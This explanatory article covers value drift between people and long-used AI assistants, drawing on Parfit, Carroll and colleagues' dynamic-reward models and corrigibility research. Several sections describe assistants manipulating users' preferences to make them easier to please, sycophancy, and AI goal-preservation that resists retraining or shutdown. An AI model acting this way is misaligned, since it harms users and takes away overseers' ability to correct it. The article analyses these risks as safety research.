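# Value drift and value anchoring when people and AI adapt to each other over years

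## What it means for values to drift or to be anchored

Value drift is gradual change in someone's values that no one decided on. An anchor is anything that pulls values back toward a reference point, such as a written commitment or, for an AI system, a training method. Both ideas also apply outside AI, but a person may now use the same AI assistant for years, and both change over that time. The person picks up habits and opinions, some of them from the assistant. The assistant gathers a record of the person, and its developer retrains it and eventually replaces it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have mostly built methods that assume what people want does not change. That assumption fits badly with long use, because a person's higher-level goals can shift a good deal over months, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out.

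*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. There is a reasonable case for serving either the earlier or the present Alice. The earlier Alice anticipated this request and told the assistant to refuse it, but the present Alice is the one who will eat the meal, and it is her life.

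The case gets harder when the assistant helps cause the change. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries about her health rather than spend years encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore ignores her original request and supports her bad eating habits, and Alice ends up genuinely satisfied and approves of how things went. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified. It is also unclear whether the later Alice would still approve if she knew how she had come to feel this way. Approval that survives examining one's values and how one came to hold them is called reflective endorsement, and satisfaction alone does not establish it.

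### Why a changed order is not yet a changed value

A preference is a ranking of particular options at a particular time, as when Alice orders a burger instead of a salad tonight. A value is a lasting standard by which someone judges many situations, so we can infer very little about Alice's values from her order. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), one of the main features of values is that they apply beyond specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes.

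Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort what people want into four layers, and a change in any of them can change what Alice eats for dinner. The lowest layer is short-term wants, such as comfort, pleasure or relief. The second is instrumental goals, which people hold because they lead to something else. Alice eats salad to lower her blood pressure, and she might drop the salad because she has taken up swimming for the same purpose. The third is identity, the longer commitments that make up who someone takes herself to be, such as a person who looks after herself. The most abstract layer is values such as security, achievement and benevolence, which guide choices across many parts of life without dictating any one of them. The borders are hazy, since "someone who looks after herself" could be an identity or a value, and Kanwal and Tran leave the exact division open in their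 formal model.

Even so, the layers show that a burger is weak evidence that Alice's values have changed. Present bias, which economists have documented well, can explain her reversal without any change in values. People often plan to wait for the better reward while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the moment approaches, though they have learned nothing new. Alice's original instruction suggests that she expected this of herself. Evidence of a changed value would have to come from many situations, such as whether she also skips check-ups, stops caring what her children eat, and no longer minds when a doctor warns her.

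Small choices can still change a person's values. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people rated an option more highly after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ordering a hundred burgers might change a value in this way, though no single order would be the moment of change. A sudden shift that soon fades is not drift, though it does affect decisions made while it lasts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports such a shift in people who talked with an AI for at most ten minutes. Their stated priorities moved toward personal concerns, but the effect had receded by the next task.

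### Drift, influence and anchors

Some definitions of drift include its cause. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for shifts that arise from interacting with an AI, and describes them as gradual, often unnoticed moves from a baseline toward a state that would not typically come about on its own. It is clearer to separate the change from its cause. Drift is then a change in values that happens slowly and without a decision. The assistant's influence is the difference between how a person's values develop with the assistant and the inaction baseline, which is how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing.

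Value drift and an assistant's influence can each occur without the other. People drift without any AI, since what they care about shifts with age, money worries and the company they keep. An assistant can also influence someone without any visible change in their values. If Alice would have grown more relaxed about food by fifty, but her assistant's daily reminders keep her as anxious as she was at forty, it has influenced her a great deal. If this goes far enough, it becomes lock-in, a state in which values or beliefs have hardened so much that reasons against them no longer change them. Calling a change drift, influence or lock-in doesn't settle whether it is good, since someone can drift toward being kinder.

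The notion of an anchor has a precise form in a 1990 model of how opinions spread, by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use as a reference point for their own work at Google DeepMind. For one person it amounts to

$$v(t+1) = a\,\bar{v}(t) + (1-a)\,v(0),$$

where $v(t)$ is her opinion at time $t$, $\bar{v}(t)$ is a weighted average of the opinions around her, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is her susceptibility. The term with $v(0)$ is the anchor: however long the process runs, her starting point keeps its share. If she starts at 0, everyone around her stays at 1 and $a$ is 0.8, she moves to 0.8 and stops there.

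Tomašev and colleagues note that a personal assistant would act as a stranger kind of anchor. It learns a model of a person's values from what she has said and done, and in their equations it pulls her toward that model. The model also follows her as she changes, but if the assistant learns slowly, it pulls her back toward the values she held some time ago. They assumed this pull in their simulation and did not measure it, but the simulation shows that an assistant could steady someone's values even if no one had written them down.

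### How each party changes

Bardi and Goodwin propose in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that people's values change both automatically and through effort. They name five things that help values change: priming, adaptation to circumstances, identification with others, the wish to stay consistent, and direct persuasion. Four routes matter most for someone who lives with an assistant for years.

Experience is the simplest way values change, because people find out what they like by trying it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for that purpose afterwards. Persuasion changes values by giving people reasons, or what seem like reasons. It can also strengthen what people already half believed, as can happen through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or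 flatter its user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Habit changes values through repetition, without any argument, because people want their values to be consistent with what they do.

Of the ways values can drift, delegation is the most specific to AI assistants. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe people who ask an AI to compare their options or to say what it would do as an expert. The researchers conjecture that over many exchanges, these people stop considering some alternatives, ask narrower questions, and become more confident without any new information. If Alice lets the assistant plan every meal, she gets out of practice at weighing health against pleasure, and the assistant's way of weighing them gradually replaces hers.

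Whether AI systems have values in the sense that people do is disputed. The word can also be used in a weaker sense, for the standards that an assistant's judgments and conduct fit across many situations. Those standards can change in four ways too. A language model produces each reply from the text that precedes it, so the context of a long conversation can change its conduct without changing the model itself. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how that context at first contains only material about the task, then fills with other things as the exchange deepens. Researchers call it persona drift when a model moves away from its trained character during a conversation. Stored memory extends such effects beyond a single chat, because an assistant that keeps notes and old conversations continues to adjust its picture of the user.

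Retraining goes deeper because it changes the model's parameters, and it usually alters the assistant for many users at once. Some developers guide it with a constitution, a written statement of the values and conduct they train their AI to have. Replacement puts a new model behind the same name, perhaps with the old memory file attached. If a developer rewrites its constitution and trains accordingly, the change is deliberate and therefore not drift, though it may feel like drift to Alice. Side effects of training that nobody planned, however, can count as drift.

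These routes can affect each other. Alice's orders go into the assistant's memory, the memory shapes its suggestions, and the suggestions shape her next orders. This is an example of co-adaptation, in which the person and the assistant each change in response to the other.

### A decision process with a changeable person in it

Computer scientists commonly use a Markov decision process to model a machine that makes decisions. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the machine, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In alignment work, a single, unchanging reward function represents what the person wants.

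Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a list of five things,

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of world states $s$, and $A$ is the set of the assistant's actions $a$. $\Theta$ is the set of evaluative states $\theta$ that the person can be in. Each $\theta$ covers everything about her that affects how she scores an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next evaluative state, so one action can both put a burger on the table and change what Alice thinks of burgers. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so Alice scores the same evening differently when she is hungry than she did when she made the plan.

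Carroll and colleagues argue in an appendix that we gain nothing by counting $\theta$ as part of the world state and writing a single reward function that depends on it. That function either implicitly scores each moment by the $\theta$ of that moment, which is a contestable choice about which self counts, or leaves the choice open.

Influence now has an exact definition. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the path of the person's evaluative states over $H$ steps, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of always doing nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

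$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, if it changes the probabilities of the paths she might take. Any difference counts, however small or welcome, and so do side effects that no one aimed at. A good teacher influences every pupil.

The baseline is the weak point because it is unclear what "nothing" means. For an assistant that Alice has used for six years, it could mean silence from today or a life in which she never had the assistant. Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default in their clickbait example, and they admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. They advise more caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define. Kanwal and Tran let the comparison vary with the setting, so the standard may be minimal intervention in one place and a human tutor in another. The amount of influence one finds will depend on the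 baseline chosen.

$\theta$ can also change without a change in values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, and a method that learns reward functions from behaviour may record this as a new $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues agree that satiation and mere changes of belief should generally not count as changes in the reward function, but they doubt that current methods can separate them from changes in preferences. So anyone claiming influence on values, and not only on $\theta$, also needs something like the four layers.

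### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their smallest example has one world state and two versions of a man named Bob, who starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, his assistant can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores an exposure at −100, and the converted Bob scores each further one at +100. The scores for doing nothing follow from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.

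| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including those when he is not the current version. The original Bob does not want to see this material even if he later comes to like it, while the converted Bob wants to be shown it even if he later stops liking it.

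If a policy runs for $H$ steps and shows Bob the material at $k$ of them, its total under the original Bob's reward function is $10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$, which is highest at $k = 0$. Under the convert's reward function, the total is $100k - 100(H-k) = 200k - 100H$, which is highest at $k = H$. No value of $k$ maximizes both totals, and choosing at random does not help, because only the expected number of exposures matters. Over ten steps, never showing the material scores 100 with the original Bob and −1,000 with the convert. Always showing it scores −1,000 and +1,000. Showing it at five steps scores −450 and 0, which is below the maximum for both. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

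This does not require anyone to weigh one Bob's scores against the other's, because each Bob would still have the same favourite policy if all the convert's scores were multiplied by a thousand. It does depend on the convert caring about what he sees. If he were indifferent, leaving him alone would be best by both sets of scores, and there would be no ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues defend their numbers as ones a person in each state might plausibly report if asked.

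Most readers will side with the original Bob, and may suspect that the mathematics leaves out something obvious. In the appendix example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 after the nudge has energised her, and the other numbers also match Bob's. Many people would lean toward the Diana whom the assistant has changed. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no formula based only on them can favour both the original Bob and the altered Diana.

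One thing the model surely misses is whether a person's beliefs are true. Bob has acquired false beliefs and Diana has not, and Kanwal and Tran do give beliefs a variable separate from preferences. On the layered account, Bob's values may not have changed at all, because he may care about honesty as much as ever and be wrong about who is lying. Carroll and colleagues concede that the problem rests partly on what the model leaves out. They reply that it will be very hard in practice to get every relevant fact from a person in a form a machine can score, and that even a separate account of beliefs would require someone to decide how those beliefs should count.

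There are several competing views about what to do about Alice and Bob. One is that the pair should keep to values fixed in advance. Another is that the assistant should follow the person's values as they change. A third is that only legitimate change is acceptable, meaning change that comes about in a way that gives the new values authority, such as through informed reflection. Critics of all three reply that stable values are the wrong aim or can't be achieved. Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions: how far an AI moves a person's values, how far an AI's own values move, what happens when both adapt at once, and who benefits.

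## Holding the partnership to values fixed in advance

People sometimes expect their values to drift and want protection from it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as only his "corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

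Parfit gives the young Russian a good reason for doing this by arguing that when our reasons rest on values, we must give priority to the values we accept now. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a man who values spontaneity and frequent risks expects to value security and status in twenty years. If this man thinks his future values are worthless, he can't coherently give them the same weight as his present ones. Expecting to grow wiser makes no difference, because someone who thinks a particular later view will be better justified has in effect already adopted it. The young Russian expects to change for the worse, so it makes sense for him to guard against it.

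But he can make the same argument at fifty, when his present values favour keeping the land. The argument explains why someone would want an anchor, but not why it should still bind him once he wants to be rid of it.

### What the wife may refuse

The wife has legal power because the document requires her consent, but her moral authority is harder to explain. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares such a promise to a general's order to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, his troops should retreat. A smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes is different, because addiction clouds his judgement when he begs for one. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly but no longer believes what he used to.

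Parfit's solution comes from his theory of personal identity. He holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that it comes in degrees. Where the connections have become weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife loved, married and made her promise to the young man. If she sincerely sees his loss of ideals as his replacement by someone else, the only person who could release her no longer exists. She is still bound, as she would be if she had promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. Her authority covers only this one decision, not the rest of her husband's life, and she has it only because the young man gave it to her.

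Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts this theory for the sake of argument and uses it to challenge the example. If promises attach to selves, one self can't bind another, yet the young man is giving away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has also lived through perhaps twenty years. If that was long enough to produce a new husband, it may have produced a new wife, who never promised anything. If she has changed only partly, she is still partly bound, but her husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, so he keeps some power to release her. Beck thinks nobody can know whether that power cancels out her remaining obligation.

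Beck's objection seems right, though limited. Parfit writes elsewhere in the book that future selves, like future generations, have no vote and need protection, which is hard to reconcile with letting a young man dispose of an older man's property. A more modest defence of the wife does not rely on separate selves. People benefit from being able to make commitments that outlast their changes of mind, and they would lose that ability if every later request cancelled the earlier one. This defence gives the young man's instruction some weight, though not enough to settle every case.

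### An assistant in the wife's place

Suppose the Russian gives this job to an AI assistant. His wife knew him when he was young, so if he asked for the land back to pay for a sick child's treatment, she could reasonably decide that he never meant the promise to cover this. An assistant would have the text of the instruction and a model of the user, and it might apply the text too literally. The wife also has a veto over only one document, whereas an assistant makes thousands of small choices, so an instruction to keep someone a socialist could affect what news it shows him.

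It is also unclear who would hold the veto. If the assistant obeys whoever is logged in, the middle-aged man can cancel the arrangement just by asking. If only the developer can cancel it, a company has taken over the wife's role without having known or loved the young man. The assistant may also have helped to change his ideals, and would then be enforcing a commitment it had helped to undermine.

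Beck's point about the wife applies even more strongly to an assistant, because its developer will probably replace the underlying model many times over twenty years. One model would then receive the promise and another would have to keep it. This is easier to fix than a change in a spouse, though, since a developer can build each new model to honour commitments that users gave to its predecessors.

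That remedy works only if both the instruction and the assistant's values hold steady. If the wife had lost her socialism as her husband did, she would have been a poor safeguard, because she would have seen nothing wrong with his request. An assistant that adapts to its user carries the same risk. Predictability also matters for ordinary decisions. Alice will never check most of what her assistant does for her, so she can delegate sensibly only if she can predict how it will decide.

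### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their goals from modification, even if no one arranges for them to do so. Later writers call this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent that chooses whichever action it predicts will best achieve its goal can consider changing that goal, but it will judge the change by the goal it has now. In a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy what it had set out to collect, so the change scores very badly by its original goal.

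The core of this is almost true by definition. Let $u$ be a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome, and let $\pi_u$ be the policy that does best by $u$. For any other utility function $u'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_u] \geq \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_{u'}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. A policy chosen to do well by some other standard can't beat the policy that is already best by this one.

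The inequality assumes that a utility function affects the world only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro lists three exceptions, which all arise because the function is physically stored. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents, so that rewriting them raises the score. Storing it might take so many resources that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. An agent might also gain by adding a preference for retaliating and letting others see it, because this would deter attacks. The last exception matters for partnerships, since by the same logic an agent could gain by adopting a value that makes others willing to trust it.

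*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the claim that rationality gives agents a reason to preserve their goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, that goal is no longer its own, so the agent is not failing to pursue a goal it has and at no point acts irrationally. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a comment restating the argument, concedes that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely. This is enough for Omohundro's argument if the agent picks whichever action most advances its present goal, because it chooses before the goal has changed. The timing problem does show that an agent could be rational without being built this way.

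The young Russian has a further reason because he thinks that keeping the land would be wrong. A participant in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* grants that such a belief might give an agent a reason not to acquire goals that would lead it to act wrongly. An AI system can have a goal without having any belief of this kind.

### A steady assistant may be steadily wrong

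An assistant that protects its goals helps Alice only as far as those goals are good for her. Suppose its developer meant it to keep her healthy, but training has so far taught it to keep her calorie count low. The developer notices that she is losing too much weight and tries to retrain it. Retraining would interfere with keeping her calories low, so a capable enough system would have a reason to prevent it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) writes that an AI learns a goal more effectively if it doesn't resist training, but that many partly learned goals give it an incentive to avoid further updates. An AI can have the same incentive to avoid being switched off. Omohundro's example is a chess robot, which can't win any more games after someone unplugs it.

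Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Hudson proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. For each action, the system predicts how much reward it would get if it could also prevent updates without giving anything up. It then picks the action with the highest prediction, considering only the present choice. Because the prediction already assumes that updates are prevented, the system gains nothing by actually trying to prevent them. Hudson shows that these goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can and discourage deliberate self-modification. They produced corrigible behaviour in tests with simple grid-based simulations and language models. The language-model tests applied the idea through prompts, which is weaker evidence than training a model on it would be.

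In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks correctability and a few other values above the agent's task. The agent has separate utility functions for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its job. Nayebi combines these five in strict order, so no amount of success at the job can make up for a loss of deference. If the calorie goal is mistaken, the assistant still lets the developer replace it.

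These proposals reduce the apparent conflict between stable and correctable AI values, because an assistant can stay willing to accept correction while its other goals remain open to change. They leave open whose corrections it should accept when people disagree. Deferring to the current user would defeat the purpose of the Russian's document, since he is the one asking to revoke it. Hudson's definition refers to changes requested through "designated channels", and whoever designates those channels has a great deal of power over an assistant that must sometimes refuse its own user.

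### Scoring every later step by the starting values

So far the anchor has been one promise or a few commitments. The idea can also govern everything an assistant does. In the model of changing values that Carroll and colleagues developed, $\theta_t$ stands for whatever affects how a person scores outcomes at step $t$. Their initial-reward objective tells the assistant to choose the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

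$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1}) \mid \pi\right],$$

where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$. The important part is the subscript on $R$, which never changes. $R_{\theta_0}$ is the reward function the person had at the start, and it scores every one of the $H$ steps, however much she has changed since. A developer could end up with this objective by learning a user's preferences once and then training an assistant to satisfy them over long interactions.

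Fixing the values in advance is appealing because the person's later opinions don't affect the assistant's score, so it seems to have nothing to gain from changing her. Carroll and colleagues show that this reasoning is wrong in two ways.

One failure is lock-in. In the earlier example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. If he doesn't want such material when he starts using the assistant, the objective works well and the assistant leaves him alone. But if he is already a convert, he scores each exposure 200 points higher than doing nothing, so the assistant always shows him the material. If he then recovers by chance, he no longer wants to see it, but the assistant still uses his original scores and converts him again.

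Lock-in can also happen from a less unfortunate start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but she enjoys each task more with practice. Putting one onion in a pot would move her preference halfway toward onion work. At some point she walks past the onions and could improve the team's score by adding one with almost no effort. A robot that maximises her initial reward would have a reason to preserve her starting preference by blocking her way, because she might otherwise come to like onion work and deliver fewer dishes.

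The other failure is that the assistant can influence a person away from the anchored values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 a step. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, because that is what the ambitious Derek wanted. After a hundred steps as a poet, his scores would add up to −1,000. The objective ignores those scores, so replacing −10 with any other number, however low, would produce the same policy.

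Their example about drinking water shows how an assistant can satisfy someone's original values by replacing them. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, which earns a perfect 0 under his original reward function instead of −1. Under his new reward function, the same day scores −5 because he is anxious and has missed his target. They admit that the case is implausible, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

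### Looser anchors

A defender of fixed values can reply that the anchor should cover only a few deep values. The Russian did not ask his wife to preserve his taste in music. Parfit recalls that between the ages of seven and twenty-four he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that this old desire still gives him a strong reason to write poems. An anchor limited to judgements about what is worthwhile would leave him free not to write them.

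It might also help Bob if he still cares about the truth and has only acquired false beliefs, because an assistant anchored to honesty would have a reason to stop reinforcing them. It would not help if his values themselves had changed before he began. Derek's case depends on whether his ambition is a desire like Parfit's or something he regards as essential to himself. Keeping the list short also has a drawback, because the broader the anchored values are, the more depends on the assistant's interpretation. For example, Alice's assistant could not determine from "health" alone whether to order one burger on her birthday.

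Scheduled revision lets the anchored values change. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the assistant replans at every step and scores the future by the person's current values. This produces different policies from a permanent anchor in two of these four situations.

| Situation | Permanent anchor to the starting values | New anchor at every step |
|---|---|---|
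| Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist | Shows him the material | Shows him the material |
| That Bob recovers by chance | Converts him again | Leaves him alone |
| Derek wants to be a poet | Pushes him into poetry | Pushes him into poetry |
| Derek is a poet and dislikes it | Keeps him at it | Stops pushing |

Revision thus releases Derek only after he has found out what the life is like. Bob remains a convert unless chance intervenes, because he asks for more of the same each time the assistant consults him. Less frequent revision would be worse for him. If the assistant updates its anchor every January and Bob recovers in March, it will convert him again long before it next consults him. But frequent revision doesn't help the Russian or Alice, whose assistant would order the fast food as soon as she changed her mind. The right interval would depend on which mistake is more likely, and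 a developer can't tell that from the person's scores.

The remaining option is to anchor the procedure for revising values and leave the values open. The Russian's document would have done this without the extra promise, because he could have recovered his land by persuading his wife that he had good reasons. Alice might require her assistant to wait a month and remind her of her original reasons before it accepts a new instruction about food. This would protect her from a passing craving while letting her correct a mistake. Anchoring the procedure would also let Derek leave poetry once he had explained why.

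Bob can pass such a test. He can wait a month, listen to the objections and sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, because his views are locked in. To catch this, a procedure would have to check how he came to hold his views as well as whether he still holds them. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express a wish about being influenced, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. The original Bob could then accept being persuaded by evidence and rule out being worn down by repetition. A Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the assistant would have left no such instruction.

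## Following the person's values as they change

The opposite policy is to serve the person as she is now. When Alice asks for fast food, her assistant orders it, and when the middle-aged Russian wants his land back, nobody stops him. The main argument for this is autonomy, the right of an adult of sound mind to run her own life. Her instruction from three years ago is evidence of what she wants, but so is everything she has done since.

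Overriding Alice's present wishes for her own good would be paternalism, and an assistant could do this more thoroughly than any friend. If a friend refuses to hand her a burger, she can argue with him or go elsewhere. An assistant that does her shopping and manages her money is harder to get around. It also has to interpret her old instruction, so its judgement, and indirectly its developer's, partly replaces hers even when it claims to be obeying her.

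Earlier selves also make mistakes, some of them unavoidable. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person, so anchoring her to her current values may keep her from the experiences that often change values. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a rational choice should weigh a person's past, present and expected future values together. On this view, Alice's earlier values count in the decision but cannot block it on their own.

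Circumstances change too. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, the values that work best drift slowly and occasionally jump, as they might after a new technology or an ecological crisis. People did not adapt in time when assistants pulled them strongly toward outdated models of their values. By the simulation's equations, if an assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its model and a person's values each month, and those values change steadily, the model ends up about ten months out of date. The simulated people benefit from fitting in with their surroundings, though the simulation's designers accept that resisting one's surroundings may sometimes be a moral necessity.

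### An assistant that starts out unsure

An assistant can follow someone's values only if it can find out what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to do this, now called an assistance game. Earlier methods inferred a person's reward function by watching her behave, and they had two flaws. A robot that copied the reward function of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. These methods also assumed that she acted as efficiently as she would alone, so they didn't allow for her changing her behavior to teach the robot.

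In an assistance game, the person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what she wants. She knows $\theta$. The robot begins with only a probability for each possible $\theta$, which it revises as it watches her. Its goal is always to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be.

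In their example, a person cares about paperclips with weight $\theta$ and staples with weight $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that expected this would conclude only that $\theta$ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she hardly minds which she gets. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Both do better when she teaches and the robot learns, though no one gave either of them that goal.

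This suits the case for autonomy, because a robot that is unsure what Alice wants has a reason to treat her new order as information. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static, so the robot can be uncertain about what Alice wants but can't represent her wants changing. If Alice ordered salads for three years and has ordered burgers for a month, the robot treats all her orders as evidence about one unchanging taste, and the salads outweigh the burgers. The more confident it was about her old taste, the longer it takes to notice the new one.

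Assistance games have since grown from about ten possible goals to roughly $10^{400}$ in *AssistanceZero* (2025). But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes the usual assumption that the human has one objective, which the robot must discover.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference differ in every round. It gives learning rules for the person and the assistant, and compares the results with the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. As the number of rounds grows, any shortfall in average reward below about 63% of that benchmark shrinks toward zero. However, all the preferences must be set before play begins, so the assistant's actions can't affect what the person wants later.

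They show what can go wrong without that condition. Suppose a person can want any of three things but has only two signals to send. A fixed code chosen in hindsight would give up on the rarest want and succeed in at least two-thirds of the rounds. An opponent who picks each want after studying how the pair has played can limit them to half, so they succeed in at least a sixth fewer of all rounds than the fixed code would, however long they practise. This is a worst case, because people's wants don't change just to confuse an assistant. But it shows that the guarantee for a changing person doesn't extend to preferences that respond to the interaction.

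### When the changed person is easier to please

While the assistant can't affect what Alice will want, it seems reasonable to score each moment by what she wants at that moment. The real-time-reward objective does this even when the assistant can affect her. It tells the assistant to choose the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$V_{\text{RT}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1}) \mid \pi\right].$$

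This differs from the permanent anchor only in the subscripts on $R$, which now change as she does. Carroll and colleagues argue that many recommender systems already optimise something similar, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

For Bob, whom the assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist, the objective gives an unpleasant answer. The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100. After that he is a convert, and he scores each of the remaining $H-1$ exposures at +100. Constant exposure therefore earns

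$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while leaving him alone earns $10H$. Over two steps, exposure earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. Conversion would also start to pay at three steps if doing nothing scored zero. The original Bob's objection counts only once, because after the first exposure he is no longer there to repeat it.

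Stuart Russell, who co-authored both the 2016 paper on assistance games and the work on Bob, had warned of this by 2019. Carroll and colleagues report his argument that a system trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. They prove a version of it for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once the assistant has changed her. Let $\bar r_{\text{old}}$ be the best long-run average reward per step that the assistant can earn without ever changing her, and $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ an average it can earn after changing her. If $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is higher and the planning horizon (the number of future steps the assistant takes into account) is long enough, every optimal policy changes her.

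The reason is that the assistant loses a limited number of points by changing her, while the benefit continues. If changing her loses it 1,000 points and she is then one point easier to please at every step, the assistant makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. Making her harder to change only delays when the assistant comes out ahead. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he reverts when the assistant leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

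The theorem doesn't show that such influence is bad, since someone who has learned to enjoy exercise may also be easier to please. The theorem also assumes that the assistant has some action that will reliably change Alice, which is an empirical question. But the objective distinguishes good changes from bad ones only by how satisfied she is afterwards. If reading better novels would make her permanently harder to please, an assistant with this objective would have a reason not to recommend them.

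### Why neither a shorter view nor hindsight solves it

Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans can help in two ways. First, if it takes fifty conversations to talk someone out of a belief, a system that plans for only one conversation can't learn to do it. Second, even when the system has time to influence someone, the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits within its planning horizon, as they do for Bob over two steps. But a short horizon can also make influence more attractive by leaving out harm that comes later.

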